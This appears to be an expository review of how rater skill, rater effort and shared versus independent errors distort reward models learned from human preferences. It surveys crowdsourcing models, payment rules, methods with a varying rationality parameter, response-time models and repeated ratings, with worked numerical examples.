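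Raters who are each 70% accurate produce very different reward models depending on whether their errors are independent or shared. With independent errors, each pair splits about 70–30, and the fitted score of the better answer is about 0.85 higher. With shared errors, the raters unanimously prefer the worse answer in 30% of pairs, so fitting raises that answer's score above the better one's by as much as the training allows. If those worse answers have something in common, such as a confident tone that hides a subtle error, the language model will learn to produce more of it.

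Developers often collect only one rating per pair of outputs, so errors can only be averaged out across similar pairs. Averaging also works less well if raters are careless in the same way, for instance if they all pick the longer answer when hurried. Novices' errors can partly cancel out if each novice is ignorant of different things. Errors therefore bias the reward more when raters share them, whether they come from lack of skill or lack of care, but the remedy depends on which of the two caused them.

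Even independent carelessness distorts the scores. The expert's choices would produce a score gap of 2.2 if she read every pair, but the gap is only 0.85 because she skips half. If raters read medical answers closely and skim recipes, the gaps between the reward model's scores for recipes will be too small.

### Crowdsourcing models of ability and effort

Researchers studied unreliable raters long before chatbots. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rate without knowing the right answers. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and scores the raters against these answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In 2009 Whitehill and colleagues added a difficulty for each item:

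P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability / difficulty))

Estimating how hard each item is helps to distinguish a good rater with hard items from a poor rater with easy ones. A 2010 model by Welinder and colleagues describes raters and items along several dimensions, so a rater can be good at some kinds of item and bad at others. But these models have no separate term for effort, so a careless expert looks like a rater of middling ability. They also rely on agreement between raters. If 100 raters are all wrong about the same 30% of pairs, Dawid and Skene's method will score all of them as perfectly accurate.

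Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, made effort a choice. In the simplest version of their model, a rater who makes no effort is right half the time, and one who makes full effort reaches her own maximum, p. With effort e anywhere between 0 and 1, this becomes

accuracy = 0.5 + e × (p − 0.5)

The careless expert has p = 0.9 and e = 0.5, while the diligent novice has p = 0.7 and e = 1. Both are 70% accurate, so we can't tell them apart by accuracy alone.

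Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a rule to pay raters for effort when the right answers are unknown. A rater earns one unit for agreeing with another rater about an item, minus the agreement expected by chance from how often each says "good" or "bad", so someone who calls everything good earns nothing. They prove that if everyone else tries hard and reports honestly, a rater does best to do the same, provided that a unit is worth enough to make up for the effort.

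If raters are rewarded for agreeing more often than chance, the reward needed to motivate careful work depends on their competence. Suppose half the items are good. Two raters who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items, compared with 50% by chance, so each earns 0.32 units per item on average. Two raters who are right 70% of the time agree on 58% and earn 0.08. If a rater needs 10 cents to make judging an item carefully worth the effort, a unit must be worth at least 31 cents to motivate the first pair and $1.25 to motivate the second.

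The rule also assumes that errors are independent. Raters who share all their mistakes always agree, so they earn 0.5 units per item, about six times as much as equally accurate raters who make different mistakes.

Testing raters before hiring them doesn't ensure that they will make an effort on the job. Dasgupta and Ghosh credit David Evans of the online education company Udacity with pointing out that students may do their best on a test that qualifies them to grade others' work, then try less hard when grading.

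### Models that let beta vary

An early method for learning from people of unequal skill used demonstrations instead of ratings. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) assume that each person takes the best action with a probability equal to her expertise and otherwise acts at random. Her expertise in a situation depends on how well her skills match those the situation requires. The method estimates everyone's expertise while it learns how to act, so it can give more weight to better demonstrators. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. When the researchers grouped chess players by rating but hid the ratings from the method, its estimate of expertise rose steadily from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest.

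Letting expertise vary between situations helped in only one experiment, in which three simulated demonstrators each did one of three tasks perfectly but acted at random 90% of the time in the other two. The method combined their strengths and scored 0.80, compared with 0.58 for the best demonstrator. In the other experiments, including those with human data, a single expertise value per person worked just as well. Expertise here includes care, since someone who often acts at random from inattention gets the same low value as someone who doesn't know what to do.

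*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets beta depend on the rater's characteristics and estimates it together with the reward. The data were 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Beta was 0.28 higher for raters aged 55–64 than for a baseline group, and 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.08 lower for people who weren't sure whether they had used one directly.

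The paper describes beta as rationality or expertise, but older raters may have taken more care. Differences in taste are a third possibility. The model assumes that everyone has the same reward function, so a group with unusual preferences will get a low beta even if its members choose carefully and well. The paper tests whether a chatbot should avoid answers whose scores are uncertain. Doing so selected better answers in 17 of 20 comparisons, but both sides of each comparison used the same reward model, so the paper doesn't test whether varying beta gives a better one.

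Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower beta for individual choices that look biased. In a well-known problem, people read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice. Most then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a bias of this kind, and the method sets

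β = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (D − θ)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which beta falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. If a rater avoids the bias, her choice keeps a high beta even though the question is a trap.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 biases. They simulated the ratings, with three biased choices for every correct one. A language model trained with the varying beta gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Training with a fixed beta lowered its accuracy to about 1.8%, whether beta was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

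Every fixed beta fails because the errors are shared. Lowering beta reduces the trust placed in each choice, but the wrong answer still has three times as many votes. If the scores for each question could move freely, the correct answer would score higher only if a correct choice had more than three times the weight of a biased one. The language model therefore has to recognise which choices are wrong. For the 21 biases that it detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed beta. For the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, little better than chance, the gain was at most one point.

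This is a form of expert assistance, and it works where the assistant is competent. It doesn't separate skill from care, because someone can get the Linda problem wrong either by not knowing the rule of probability or by answering in a hurry. No real raters took part, so the results also don't show how often people's ratings contain such biases.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives each rater a single reliability score and puts more weight on comparisons where reliable raters agree. This weighting should help with scattered errors, but it also gives full weight to a mistake that all the reliable raters share.

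### Most raters spot a typo but miss a conceptual error

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering whether raters lack skill or care. In its experiment, 2,784 people saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew the right answers.

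Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Some of these misses could come from people who accepted whatever the AI had suggested. But in one table, only 21% of people accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Accepting everything without reading would have given the right answer, and guessing at random would have been right half the time, so the main cause must be a shared misunderstanding. A vote among 100 such people would almost always be wrong.

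Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no clear difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, but that the bonus may also have been too small or too hard to win. Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower people were somewhat more accurate in an analysis that controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

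There was some evidence that participants avoided effort. They rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right value after each rejection. But they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy stayed between 66% and 68%. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Scepticism may affect where people direct their effort, though it is neither skill nor effort itself.

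Developers often use attention checks to remove careless raters, but these checks can also exclude people who find the task hard. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people marked errors in summaries and could earn a bonus by passing two checks. Only 24% passed. Many of the others marked too much, and the researchers suspect that they marked statements as false when they couldn't quickly find them in a long source text. Shorter texts might have helped these people more than a larger bonus.

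Improving skill takes longer. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that new annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy in labelling videos. The project also paid them more for accurate work, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training.

### Fast raters may be skilled, careless or certain

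A rater who works fast may be skilled rather than careless. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept one very fast rater because the rater was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. A simple minimum time per pair would have excluded this person, possibly the most skilled in the study.

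*ResponseRank* treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference. In simulations, it needed 61–83% as much data as the standard method to reach the same accuracy. But on MultiPref, a dataset of real ratings by 227 crowdworkers, response times helped little, perhaps because they included time spent writing justifications and answering other questions. Agreement between raters worked better, and raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Agreement can still mislead, as already described, because raters who share a mistake appear to strongly prefer the wrong answer.

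Two papers from 2026 instead use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* shows that choices alone aren't always enough for a reward model to adapt to new kinds of rater, and that response times can fill the gap. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses times to estimate the average preference of a mixed group of anonymous raters. Both build on a simple relation:

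(share choosing A − share choosing B) / average time = value gap / boundary

The first paper fixes the boundary at the same value for everyone, and the second estimates one boundary for the whole group, so both assume that all raters are equally careful. Suppose two raters both value A at 1 unit more than B, but the careful one has a boundary of 1 and the hasty one a boundary of 0.5. The ratio of the value difference to the boundary is 1 for the careful rater and 2 for the hasty one, so the hasty rater's preference appears twice as strong. A learner trained only on their choices would make the opposite mistake and infer a weaker preference for the hasty rater, who makes more errors.

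Many developers couldn't use these methods yet anyway, because standard datasets of preferences for language models don't record response times.

### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a comparison helps to separate random errors from stable ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this rate if each person picked the answer they really preferred 80% of the time, with independent errors (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, and some people may have remembered their first choice or changed their minds.

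Asking raters the same question twice doesn't reveal stable mistakes, since a novice who misunderstands the question will give the same wrong answer both times. Discussion might reveal some of them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, reports that its researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. In a discussion, one person can point out something a colleague overlooked or teach her something she didn't know, but can also pass on a mistake. To tell these possibilities apart, a developer needs some comparisons with known answers, and could then check whether raters' errors on them shrink with higher pay, with training or with neither.
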